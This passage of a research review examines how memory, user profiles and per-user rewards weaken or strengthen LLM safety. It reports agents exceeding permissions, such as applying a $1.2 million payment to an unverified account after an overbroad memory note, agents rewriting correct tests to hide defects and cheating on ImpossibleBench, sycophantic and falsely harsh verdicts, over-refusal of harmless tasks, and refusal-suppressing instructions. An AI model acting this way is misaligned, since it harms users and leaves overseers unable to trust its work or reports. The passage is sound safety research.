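Cao and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, models still represented harmful requests as harmful but were less likely to refuse them. With memory, by contrast, the representation of the request itself seems to change. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because any everyday text added to a prompt might shift the activations in the same direction. A comparison with irrelevant memories would help separate the two explanations.

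Models also represent the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides a user's persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies its own small set of directions in the model's activations. A prompt's position along these directions predicts whether the model will refuse, and shifting the activations along them changes the profile that the model infers for the user. These findings suggest that a memory could affect refusals by changing the inferred profile, but the evidence linking these directions to refusals is predictive, which is weaker than causal evidence.

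A memory full of friendly conversations might also change the role the model adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the model's own persona, not the user's. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations toward a compliant persona, its refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Removing the persona direction in the late layers restored the normal refusal rate, while removing a random direction did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal but the persona keeps the model from expressing it. Their experiment changed activations directly, so it doesn't establish that a stored memory has this effect.

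### Detection and reflection

The remedy in PS-Bench leaves the retrieved memories in the prompt and works in two steps. A language model first reads the request and the memories and flags any memories that might make the request seem acceptable. It then writes a reminder of two to four sentences telling the main model not to let personal details soften its response to unsafe requests.

With GPT-4o mini, the reminder cut the harmful-response rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem. The model's rate without memory was 23.1%, so with MemOS and MemU it became safer than it had been before personalization.

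Guo and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that intent legitimation causes much of the damage. But the reminder also lists broad kinds of content to refuse, which weakens that evidence. A model that ends up below its original rate has probably become more cautious in general, as well as less swayed by the memories.

The effect on usefulness varied by memory system. On questions about users' past conversations, a score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 35.6 to 37.6 with MemOS, but fell from 28.2 to 27.5 with MemU and from 24.4 to 15.3 with A-Mem. These questions test whether the model can still use its memory, so the scores don't show whether it now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

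### Permission for one task becomes a general rule

Agents can do damage without answering any harmful request. In experiments from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to do a routine chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user replies with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finishes the chore and writes a memory note. In a new session, the researchers load that note and give the agent a different task with much higher stakes.

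For example, after one such chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did not want to be asked for confirmation before actions. The later task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten attempts without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten attempts with it.

The researchers distinguish two ways this can happen. An agent may write an overbroad note, recording permission for one deletion as permission for everything. Or it may overapply an accurate record, treating permission for one deletion as a sign of what the user wants elsewhere.

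They define both in terms of scope. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the user's original instruction applies, and sc(m) those the memory's wording covers. A memory is overbroad if sc(m) extends beyond sc(H). An agent overapplies a memory if it acts on the memory outside sc(m). With a raw transcript of the conversation, the two scopes are the same because the transcript records exactly what happened, so any mistake it causes must come from overapplication.

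The two problems call for different remedies. If an agent always followed its notes to the letter, an overbroad note would make it act without asking on every later task, so its rate of harmful actions would equal the share of tasks on which it should have asked. Accurate notes would be enough to prevent this. But an agent that overapplies its memories can do harm even when its notes are perfect.

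The main test used 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life. In each, inspecting the situation reveals a reason to ask the user before acting. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent acted without asking.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
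| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In another 100 scenarios, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. Notes about skipping confirmation also made agents skip these checks. Across both tests and both subject areas, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and to 35–58% for Opus 4.7. The agents took these actions despite instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

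The effect is far larger than the one in PS-Bench. In the 200 confirmation scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's average odds of acting unsafely rose about 800-fold, corresponding to a reward gap of 6.7β. One reason may be that the notes contain direct instructions to skip the check, while PS-Bench's memories only make a request seem more innocent.

Both kinds of error contributed. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the user's instruction. Opus 4.7 wrote in one note to skip approval "even for irreversible actions", which the user had never said. But the transcripts, which cannot be overbroad, also raised the rate of unsafe actions in every model. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so reading an agent's notes is a poor way to tell whether they are safe.

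The user's own words may partly explain this. "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably be a standing request, and providers do let users relax some checks. It is much less plausible that a user who says it about an old file also means it for a large payment. A less direct instruction, to "prioritize speed" on a chore, also led to notes that raised the rate of unsafe actions, to 51–72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28% for Opus 4.7.

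Newer Claude models were mostly less affected, and Fable 5 hardly at all. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than any of the Claude models, and only 15% of them stated a standing rule, but they still raised its rate of unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke the failure and loaded each note automatically, so the rates do not show how often the failure happens in real products.

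### Learned procedures that hide defects

Agents also remember how they solved past problems. In another experiment, agents completed ten sessions in which a software test was outdated and updating it was the right solution. They then faced 50 programs in which the test was correct and the code was broken. In one program, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights.

When agents had their notes, they often rewrote the correct test so that it no longer detected the defect. The rate rose from 11% to 78% for Sonnet 4.6, from 5% to 41% for Opus 4.8 and from 0% to 5% for Fable 5. This loss of safety came from experience with tasks, not from a personal preference, but a memory that stores preferences may well store procedures too.

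On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification, similar notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%, but this counts runs that reached the message limit as honest. Among the runs Fable 5 finished, cheating rose from 22% to 34%, so the strongest model in the experiment was probably less resistant to the notes than its overall rate suggests.

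### Agreement, criticism and factual errors

Some of the evidence on honesty comes from real users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's context, and had a language model judge whether the answers pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

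A memory profile condensed from the conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, but did not change significantly when given the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either, so memory evidently need not make a model sycophantic.

Some of the increase in agreeableness depended little on the user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, when the prompt contained artificial conversations unrelated to any participant. By contrast, tailoring of political explanations to the user's views increased only when the model could infer those views correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results with synthetic profiles fit this pattern, since a profile of someone else made little difference.

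*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISK, a benchmark that separates the effects of a user profile from those of retrieved memories. It gives 13 models the same questions with a profile, with memories, with both and with neither. Its sycophancy score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that answers drift less toward the user's preferences. A profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10, while memories lowered it only to 73. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55 to 1 with a profile and to 45 with memories. The profile also did more harm than the memories in most of the other models.

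These drops are probably less serious than they look. The score penalizes any drift toward the user's preferences, which the user may want on questions of taste or lifestyle. The drops were smaller on factual tests. A profile reduced accuracy on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by at most 4.3 percentage points, although the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

Asking a model to first consider whether it needs the personal information only partly reduced sycophancy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had both a profile and memories, this raised its sycophancy score (higher is better) from 0.4 to 21, compared with 55 without personalization. This approach was much better at stopping models from mentioning irrelevant personal details, so an answer that looks impersonal can still be sycophantic.

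A user's history can also make a model's answers less accurate, even when the user hasn't asked it to agree. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, found that models sometimes give answers that match a user's past conversations instead of the truth. They attribute this to overlap between the model's representations of personal and factual information. Adjusting the model's activations while it answered substantially improved factual accuracy and kept the personalization.

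Flattery is only one possible direction of error. Liang and colleagues also had users ask for kindness after a painful event, or for strict feedback after earlier praise had left errors uncorrected. Notes from the kindness requests made every Claude model 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two. Opus 4.7 also missed more errors in the user's mathematics (21.8% compared with 15.6%).

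Notes from the requests for strictness made models call sound arguments flawed. Opus 4.7 did this about 60% of the time, up from about 1%. Fable 5 did it 54% of the time, although it had largely resisted the notes about confirmation, so a model that resists one kind of memory may still be vulnerable to another. The test used only 40 sound arguments, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

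### When context gives a reason for care

An answer that is safe for most people can endanger one user, as in Luo and colleagues' example of medication doses, and a model can only prevent that if it knows something about the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which tests whether models act on such information. The benchmark pairs 1,507 requests with profiles that make them risky, such as that of someone with a medical condition or a criminal record, and 429 requests with the profile of a healthy person who has no criminal record.

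All the models received the profile, but on average they refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. The refusal rate for the healthy person was almost the same, which suggests that most of the models made little use of the profile.

| Model | Refused for the at-risk user | Refused for the healthy user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.4% | 5.1% |
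| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The comparison is approximate because the two sets of requests are not identical. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have used the profile to protect people, while Gemma-2-27B refused the healthy user more often. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

It helped to prompt the model in two steps, first to list what it should avoid doing for this user and then to answer with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals of risky requests rose to 83.5%, while it fulfilled slightly more of the healthy user's requests than before. The average across 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, so the method depends on a model that can already reason well about the risks.

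Refusal is also a crude measure of protection. Under U-SafeBench, a model should refuse to help someone with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita, or to tell someone with an arson conviction how to start a fire quickly. Many people would find such refusals patronizing or unfair. An answer that explained the risk and offered an alternative could protect some users better, but it would fail the benchmark if it also fulfilled the request.

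In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) used 176 tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark to test whether personal context makes an agent more or less likely to carry out crimes and other harmful tasks. Some prompts contained no personal information, others included a short biography about an office job and hobbies, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography.

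Context usually made the agents somewhat safer. DeepSeek 3.2's average score for completing harmful tasks fell from 38.9% without a biography to 32.1% with one and 29.2% with the disclosure. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 51.8% to 46.9% and 45.1%. The disclosure's additional effect was modest and often not statistically reliable. Similar sentences about a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have this effect.

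Disclosing a mental health condition could reduce a model's helpfulness more than it improved safety. With the disclosure, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 95.5% of harmful tasks, up from 94.3%, but it also refused 46.0% of harmless ones, up from 27.8%. The protection was also easy to bypass. After a short instruction designed to suppress refusals, DeepSeek 3.2 scored above 83% on harmful tasks whatever the prompt said about the user.

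### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

DeepSeek-V3.2 became more willing to answer harmful requests when given PS-Bench's memories, but less willing to complete harmful tasks when given Yildirim's biographies, so the model alone can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that PS-Bench retrieved memories that resembled the request, which could supply an innocent explanation for it. Yildirim's biographies contained details such as an office job and a liking for films, which don't explain why someone would ask for help with a crime.

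The effect also depends on the kind of fact stored. A pregnancy or an eating disorder can be a reason to withhold help that would be fine for someone else. A hobby, a past permission or a request for kindness can be a reason to give help, skip a check or soften a judgment. But a vulnerability does not always make a model more careful. Deborah's losses and reliance on the assistant coincided with the largest increase in harmful answers. A model may respond to distress with more caution or with more eagerness to please.

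One possible rule is to let personal context tighten restrictions but never loosen them. The provider would check a request without the user's profile or memory, then check whether anything known about the user makes it riskier. It would block any request that failed either check. This should prevent a remembered hiking trip from making a request about arson seem acceptable, while still allowing a medical condition to rule out a dangerous dose.

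*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guard that could perform the second check. The guard builds a profile from the user's chat history, gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, offers an alternative or refuses. It would satisfy the rule only if a profile could raise the score but never lower it. Otherwise, it could make the same mistake as the models in PS-Bench.

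The rule has drawbacks. A pharmacist's profile could not allow an answer to a question about lethal doses that the shared model refuses. The rule would also not reduce over-refusal, because each sensitive fact could add restrictions. For agents, Liang and colleagues suggest a less rigid version, in which the system stores each permission with the task it came from and asks the user before relying on it for an irreversible action.

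Honesty needs a different rule because neither kind of error is the cautious choice. Requests for kindness led models to miss real errors, and requests for strictness led them to invent errors. A model can adapt its tone and level of detail to how the user likes to receive criticism, but its verdict, such as whether a proof is correct, should stay the same. PFQABench, the test set introduced in *When Personalization Misleads*, checks for this kind of consistency. Half of its 1,000 questions require the user's history to answer, and the other half have factual answers that should be the same for everyone.

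## Can a user's reward and a safety reward be added together safely?

A provider that trains or steers a model with one user's reward can add a second reward for safety. A harmful answer then gains points for pleasing the user and loses points for the harm:

R = w_s·r_safe + w_u·r_user

The weights w_s and w_u set how much the safety reward and the user's reward count in the sum. With any fixed weights, the sum probably keeps the model safe for most users, but a strong enough user preference can outweigh the safety reward. If the two rewards have mismatched scales or the safety reward contains errors, a much weaker preference can be enough than one would expect from the weights.

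### The limit on a user's preference

Let Δ_user be the amount by which the user's reward scores a harmful answer above a refusal, and let Δ_safe be the amount by which the safety reward scores the refusal above the harmful answer. Using R as the reward in the formula for π_u changes the log-odds of the harmful answer, compared with π_0, by

(w_u·Δ_user − w_s·Δ_safe) / β

The harmful answer becomes less likely than under π_0 if Δ_user is below w_s·Δ_safe/w_u, and more likely if Δ_user is above it.

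Suppose both weights are 0.5, Δ_safe is 3, and π_0 complies with a harmful request 1% of the time. The limit is then 3. The table compares a user just below the limit with one just above it.

| User's gap | How often the user would pick the harmful answer | Compliance at β = 0.5 | Compliance at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 0.4% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.7% | 60% |

The first user's model is safer than the original, even though this user usually prefers the harmful answer. The second user's preference for harmful answers is only slightly stronger, but at β = 0.1 their model complies with harmful requests more often than not. Changing β does not change how strong a preference must be to make the model less safe than the original, but a small β makes the loss of safety much larger once a preference is that strong.

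Gaps above 3 may be rare. If gaps on some request followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 1,350 users in a million would have one. A user could also have a large gap without wanting anything harmful. The experiment with short summaries showed that a perfectly consistent preference implies an unlimited reward, so a user who always picks the more direct answer could have a very large gap.

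The provider can raise w_s, but no fixed ratio of weights can offset an unlimited gap. A higher w_s also amplifies all the safety reward's mistakes about harmless requests. If the safety reward slightly favors refusing a harmless question about medication, doubling w_s doubles the push toward refusal.

### Bounding the user's reward

A more reliable remedy is to limit the user's reward itself. If the provider clips every score to between −c and c, no user's gap can exceed 2c. The sum then protects every user as long as

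c < w_s·Δ_safe / (2·w_u)

In the example, c must be below 1.5. If the second user's reward scores the harmful answer 2 and the refusal −2, clipping at c = 1 changes these scores to 1 and −1. This reduces the gap from 4 to 2 and compliance at β = 0.1 from 60% to 0.007%. LoRe's weighted averages also limit a user's gap, but only to the largest gap among the common rewards.

Clipping loses some personalization, because two answers that both score above c get the same reward. A smooth function such as c·tanh(r/c) keeps their order but shrinks the difference between them. The provider also has to center the scores first, since a constant added to every score could push them all past the upper bound and make them equal.

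The guarantee holds only where the safety reward favors the refusal by Δ_safe. Training on harmless requests can still weaken refusals unless it also applies the safety reward to harmful requests.

### Adding the rewards during training

The direct approach, multi-objective RLHF, runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards and needs a new training run for every combination of weights. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), which takes less compute and has the same ideal solution.

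MODPO trains on preference pairs for one objective and brings in the others through a correction to the DPO loss. With the user's pairs as the training data, π_0 as the reference and h(y) = log[π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)], the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( (β/w_u)·(h(y_w) − h(y_l)) − (w_s/w_u)·(r_safe(x,y_w) − r_safe(x,y_l)) ) ]

If the user preferred the less safe answer, the second term makes the loss smaller, so training pushes the policy toward that answer less strongly than it would push toward the safer one if the user had preferred that.

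Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a general preference for helpfulness in place of a user's reward. They trained models at six different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, from harmlessness alone to helpfulness alone. MODPO's trade-offs between the two were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF, and each model took 4 GPU hours to train instead of 14. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can score well on harmlessness just by refusing.

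These results may not carry over to personal data. MODPO computes its safety term only on the pairs it trains on. In these experiments those pairs included harmful requests, but one user's pairs may include none. Multi-objective RLHF avoids this problem if the provider adds harmful requests to the training prompts, because it can score whatever the policy writes in response.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions and OpenAI's GPT-4o update both used weighted sums of rewards, but they trained models that all users shared. Neither shows what would happen with millions of separate user rewards.

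### Averaging the weights of separate models

Another early approach trains one model per reward and then averages the models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start all the models from the same weights, train each on its own reward and combine them as

θ = λ₁·θ₁ + … + λ_N·θ_N, where every λ is at least 0 and they sum to 1

θ_i stands for all the weights of model i. Changing the mix requires no further training, so a provider could offer each user a different mix.

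Whether this has the same effect as averaging the rewards depends on how far training moved the models. For small changes, a model's log-probabilities vary almost linearly with its weights. Averaging the weights then averages the log-probabilities, and if each model is the ideal policy for its own reward, the mixture has log-probabilities of about

log π_0(y|x) + (λ₁·r₁(x,y) + … + λ_N·r_N(x,y))/β

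plus a constant for each prompt. This is the ideal policy for the averaged reward. For larger changes the approximation fails, and the average may behave like neither model.

Rame and colleagues therefore treat the equivalence as a working hypothesis. They prove that it holds approximately in a simplified case, where the rewards are quadratic and the models' weights stay close together. In experiments with LLaMA-7B, they compared the trade-offs from averaging models with the trade-offs from training on weighted sums of the rewards. On a measure where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 and weighted sums 0.340 for news summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The two methods were about equally good, but the rewards measured qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. Harmlessness might behave differently, because a small change in a model's weights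 can turn a refusal into a full answer.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the same averaging to personal styles. The researchers trained six models, one for each style (simple or expert, brief or detailed, friendly or unfriendly), then merged the three that matched a user's choices. Human raters preferred the merged models in 55% of comparisons with other methods. A single model trained on all the combinations did slightly better, at 59%. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of personal fit, ordinary RLHF did best. None of the six rewards measured harmlessness, and the experiment did not test it.

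A provider could add a seventh model trained for safety, but that model would need a guaranteed share of the mix, because an equal share would shrink as the user chose more preferences. Suppose the safety model lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer by 6, while each preference model raises them by 1. In the linear approximation, an equal mix of the safety model and three preference models lowers the log-odds by 0.75. With nine preference models, the mix raises them by 0.3.

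*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about harmlessness. It trained adapters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on Qwen2.5-7B and tested seven mixes. Each mix was scored by the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low. Rewarded Soups scored 0.688 with only the helpfulness adapter, 0.543 with only the harmlessness adapter and 0.760 with half of each. The unmodified model scored about 0.75.

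The harmlessness setting scored low because its model, though almost perfectly safe (0.998), gave poor answers (0.408), mostly by refusing too much. That setting used a single adapter, so there was nothing to average, and the result does not support Karmakar and colleagues' conclusion that averaging fails to stop one objective from taking over. The mixed settings avoided this collapse, which is mildly encouraging for weight averaging, though none of the adapters came from an individual user.

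### Adding the rewards while the model writes

Decoding methods can apply the sum without retraining the policy. In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use one reward model for many preferences. At each step, the method considers the ten tokens that the policy finds most likely and picks the one with the highest value of

log π_0(token) + s·w_p·log[π̂(token)/π̂_ref(token)]

The logarithm on the right is a list of learned features, w_p contains the user's weights on them, and s sets how strongly the preferences count. A higher s acts like a lower β in the formula for π_u.

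The PAD paper compares PAD with earlier methods on a Llama-3-8B model, asking for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor at once. A separate reward model scores each quality, so the columns are not on a common scale.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| MODPO | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.90 |
| Personalized Soups | −0.72 | 0.73 | −0.30 |
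| Rewarded Soups | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| PAD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

PAD made the answers much funnier and slightly less helpful, with harmlessness almost unchanged. But when Chen and colleagues raised s too far, helpfulness and harmlessness both fell. The prompts were mostly ordinary open-ended requests, so the harmlessness scores are weak evidence of whether the model would still refuse dangerous ones.

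CoPe, from 2025, has no separate safety reward at all. Bu, Jung and colleagues, in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, first train an adapter on one user's writing. While the model writes, they compare the personalized model π_user with its base π_base and pick the token with the highest value of

log π_user(token) − α·log π_base(token)

A token is eligible only if π_user gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. The contrast favors whatever distinguishes the user from the base model. On average across five writing tasks, CoPe's output overlapped with the user's real text 10.6% more than the output of a model trained only for the task, and 5.7% more than that of an ordinary personal adapter. Bu and colleagues set α to 0.1 or 0.3.

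The same formula can work against a refusal. It equals

log[π_user(token)/π_base(token)] + (1 − α)·log π_base(token)

so it counts the user's implied reward in full but discounts the base model's own judgment, including any safety training, by α. Suppose π_base begins a refusal 99% of the time and a harmful answer 1% of the time, while the user's adapter has raised the harmful opening to 21%. Always picking the adapter's most likely token would still produce a refusal. With α = 0.3, CoPe picks the harmful opening instead. With α = 0.1, it does so once the adapter gives that opening a probability of about 39%. This is a calculation, not a measured result, since the experiments covered tasks such as headlines and reviews.

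Later methods guide whole sentences or steps instead of single tokens. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) scores each candidate sentence for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Swiss-Knife has a small model propose seven continuations at each step, scores them with the three adapters, and compares them in pairs before choosing one.

On average across the seven mixes, Swiss-Knife raised quality from 0.70 to 0.80 and honesty from 0.65 to 0.68, but lowered safety from 0.975 to 0.964. Changing the weight on harmlessness had little effect on safety, which was 0.955 with only the helpfulness adapter and 0.973 with only the harmlessness adapter. One likely reason is that the model proposing the continuations already had safety training, so few of them were harmful. The method is also slow, producing 2 tokens a second compared with 25 for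 the unmodified model.

### When the rewards have different scales

Karmakar and colleagues prove that a reward's influence on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores, so equal weights give more influence to the reward whose scores vary more. In their experiment, harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as honesty scores. With equal weights, harmlessness would have had 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. When they turned off all normalization, the honesty score fell from 0.66 to 0.41, while safety hardly changed.

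In that case the mismatch favored safety, but with personal rewards it could as easily work against it. If one user's reward model gives scores twice as spread out as another's, the same w_u doubles the gap for that user and halves the protection. A provider that sets the same safety weight for everyone therefore doesn't give every user the same level of safety.

The usual remedy for mismatched reward scales is to subtract each reward's average and divide by its standard deviation before adding. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that normalizing each reward separately improved an image model on both of the qualities being rewarded. But normalizing within a small group of answers can erase the difference between a serious harm and a mild preference. If the group contains one refusal and one harmful answer, the gap between them becomes 2 on each reward, whatever it was originally. If the safety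 reward favored the refusal by 10 and the user reward favored the harmful answer by 0.1, the two then cancel out at equal weights.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar problem in a search agent. Giving every reward the same variance weakened the reward for correct answers, which should have dominated. Simply adding the rewards also failed, because the agent collected the secondary rewards while its accuracy fell. The only method that worked was to withhold the secondary rewards unless the answer was correct. Safety is more like correctness here than like one of two equally important image qualities.

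*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in three other ways of combining scores. Ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores, scaling each reward between its lowest and highest score is sensitive to outliers, and averages computed in advance may not suit new kinds of prompt. For safety, computing the scale in advance still seems the better choice, because a severe harm then keeps its large penalty. The provider would need to check that the scale works for each user's reward on harmful requests, which the user's own data rarely includes.

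### Errors where the user's reward pushes hardest

The limit also assumes that the safety reward penalizes every harmful answer. If it fails to penalize even a few, the user's reward can push the policy toward those answers.

Errors in the safety reward can remove the protection that the sum seemed to give the user with a gap of 2. Suppose the safety reward misses 1 in 100 of the harmful answers π_0 would give, scoring them the same as refusals. With β = 0.1, the sum makes the other 99% far rarer but multiplies the odds of the missed answers by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Under the ideal policy, compliance is then 69%, compared with 0.007% without the errors. With β = 0.5, it stays at 0.4%, so a strong KL penalty gives substantial protection against such errors.

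Actual training would probably fall well short of 69%, because π_0 gives one of the missed answers only once in 10,000 tries and reinforcement learning may never come across it. But personalization makes finding such an answer more likely, since different users' rewards push toward different kinds of answers. An error that one shared training run never finds could turn up in some of a million personal runs. Clipping doesn't solve this, because any positive user gap makes the harmful answer more likely where Δ_safe is zero.

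Errors of this kind are not rare, as the reward models in the personalization-tax experiments showed.

The way the system chooses among candidate answers can reduce the effect of small scoring errors. If it always takes the top score, a tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly equal answers. Karmakar and colleagues prove that comparing answers in pairs and then sampling makes the choice change more gradually. In a test with only a harmlessness reward, the average toxicity score was 0.089 when every comparison had a clear winner and 0.047 when comparisons allowed for uncertainty. Some of the reduction may have come from evasive answers to harmless prompts. They also found that sampling sometimes let through mildly harmful text where the model should have declined. They suggest discarding candidates above a harmfulness threshold before choosing, which sets a hard limit instead of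 relying on a sum alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly adds a veto to its normalized rewards.

### Who chooses the weight on harmlessness

Several of these methods treat harmlessness as a preference like any other. Zhou and colleagues' range of models, meant to serve groups with different values, includes one that gives harmlessness no weight. PAD's users can ask for humor or helpfulness alone, which leaves harmlessness out of the guidance. Swiss-Knife allows any harmlessness weight from 0 to 1 and can change it between requests, although Karmakar and colleagues present this mainly as a way for operators to keep up with new safety rules.

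If the safety reward has a weight of zero, the limit on the user's gap is also zero. Any user reward that even slightly favors a harmful answer then makes that answer more likely, and only π_0 and the KL penalty keep its probability down. The same is true of Personalized Soups and CoPe, since neither has a safety reward.

Rewarded Soups also lets users choose the mix, but Rame and colleagues endorse "personalization within bounds" and suggest that carefully inspected ingredient models could set those bounds. If no ingredient makes a harmful answer more likely than π_0 does, then in the linear approximation no mix the user chooses does either. A provider could test a few dozen ingredients thoroughly, but it would also have to test mixes, because the approximation may fail when individually safe models are combined.

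## Do safety constraints hold for every user, and who should set them?

A provider can set a limit on harm instead of giving safety a fixed weight. Training then strengthens the penalty on harmful answers for as long as the model exceeds the limit. This can handle strong user preferences better than a weighted sum, in which a large enough preference can always outweigh safety. But the published methods mostly limit average harm, so a provider can meet the limit while some users' versions are very unsafe. Protecting every user requires a separate limit on each personalized version. There is more disagreement about what those limits should forbid and who should decide.

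### How Safe RLHF enforces a limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *Safe RLHF*. They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They then trained a reward model r on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model c on the harmlessness judgments. They trained the cost model to score the more harmful of two answers higher, and to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

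Ideally, no answer would ever have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d

Training also includes the usual KL penalty. To enforce the limit, the method rewards the policy for r − λ·c, where λ is a number that changes during training. One update has four steps:

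1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers.
2. The training program updates its running average of the cost and subtracts the limit d.
3. It changes the policy's weights to increase (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the step stable as λ grows.
4. It updates λ by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − d), where α sets the speed.

In the second round of training, λ started at 0.5, α was 0.04 and d was −3. If the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit, ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, which raises λ from 0.50 to 0.52. If the average cost stays at −1, λ reaches 0.82 after ten updates, and the cost's share of the combined weight grows from 33% to 45%. Once the average cost falls below −3, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more.

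Over three rounds, the share of answers that people labeled harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful. Some of the improvement probably came from better data, because between rounds the researchers added new prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing λ. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right λ gives the same ideal policy, so the method's main advantage is that it finds this weight during training.

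Even a strict limit on the average allows some harmful answers. If 90% of answers score −4 and 10% score +6, the average is −3 and the limit holds. The limit also applies only to predicted harm, and the third-round cost model correctly classified answers as safe or harmful 86% of the time.

### Testing the limit on new prompts

A model can meet the limit on its training prompts by luck and break it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced HC-RLHF to control this risk. During training, the estimated average cost plus a safety margin has to stay below the limit. The finished model then answers m prompts that the researchers held back, and they calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

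U = mean cost + t·s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on δ, the chance of error that the provider will accept. If U is at or below the limit, the provider can release the model. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the provider can keep the original model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most δ if the sample average follows a normal distribution.

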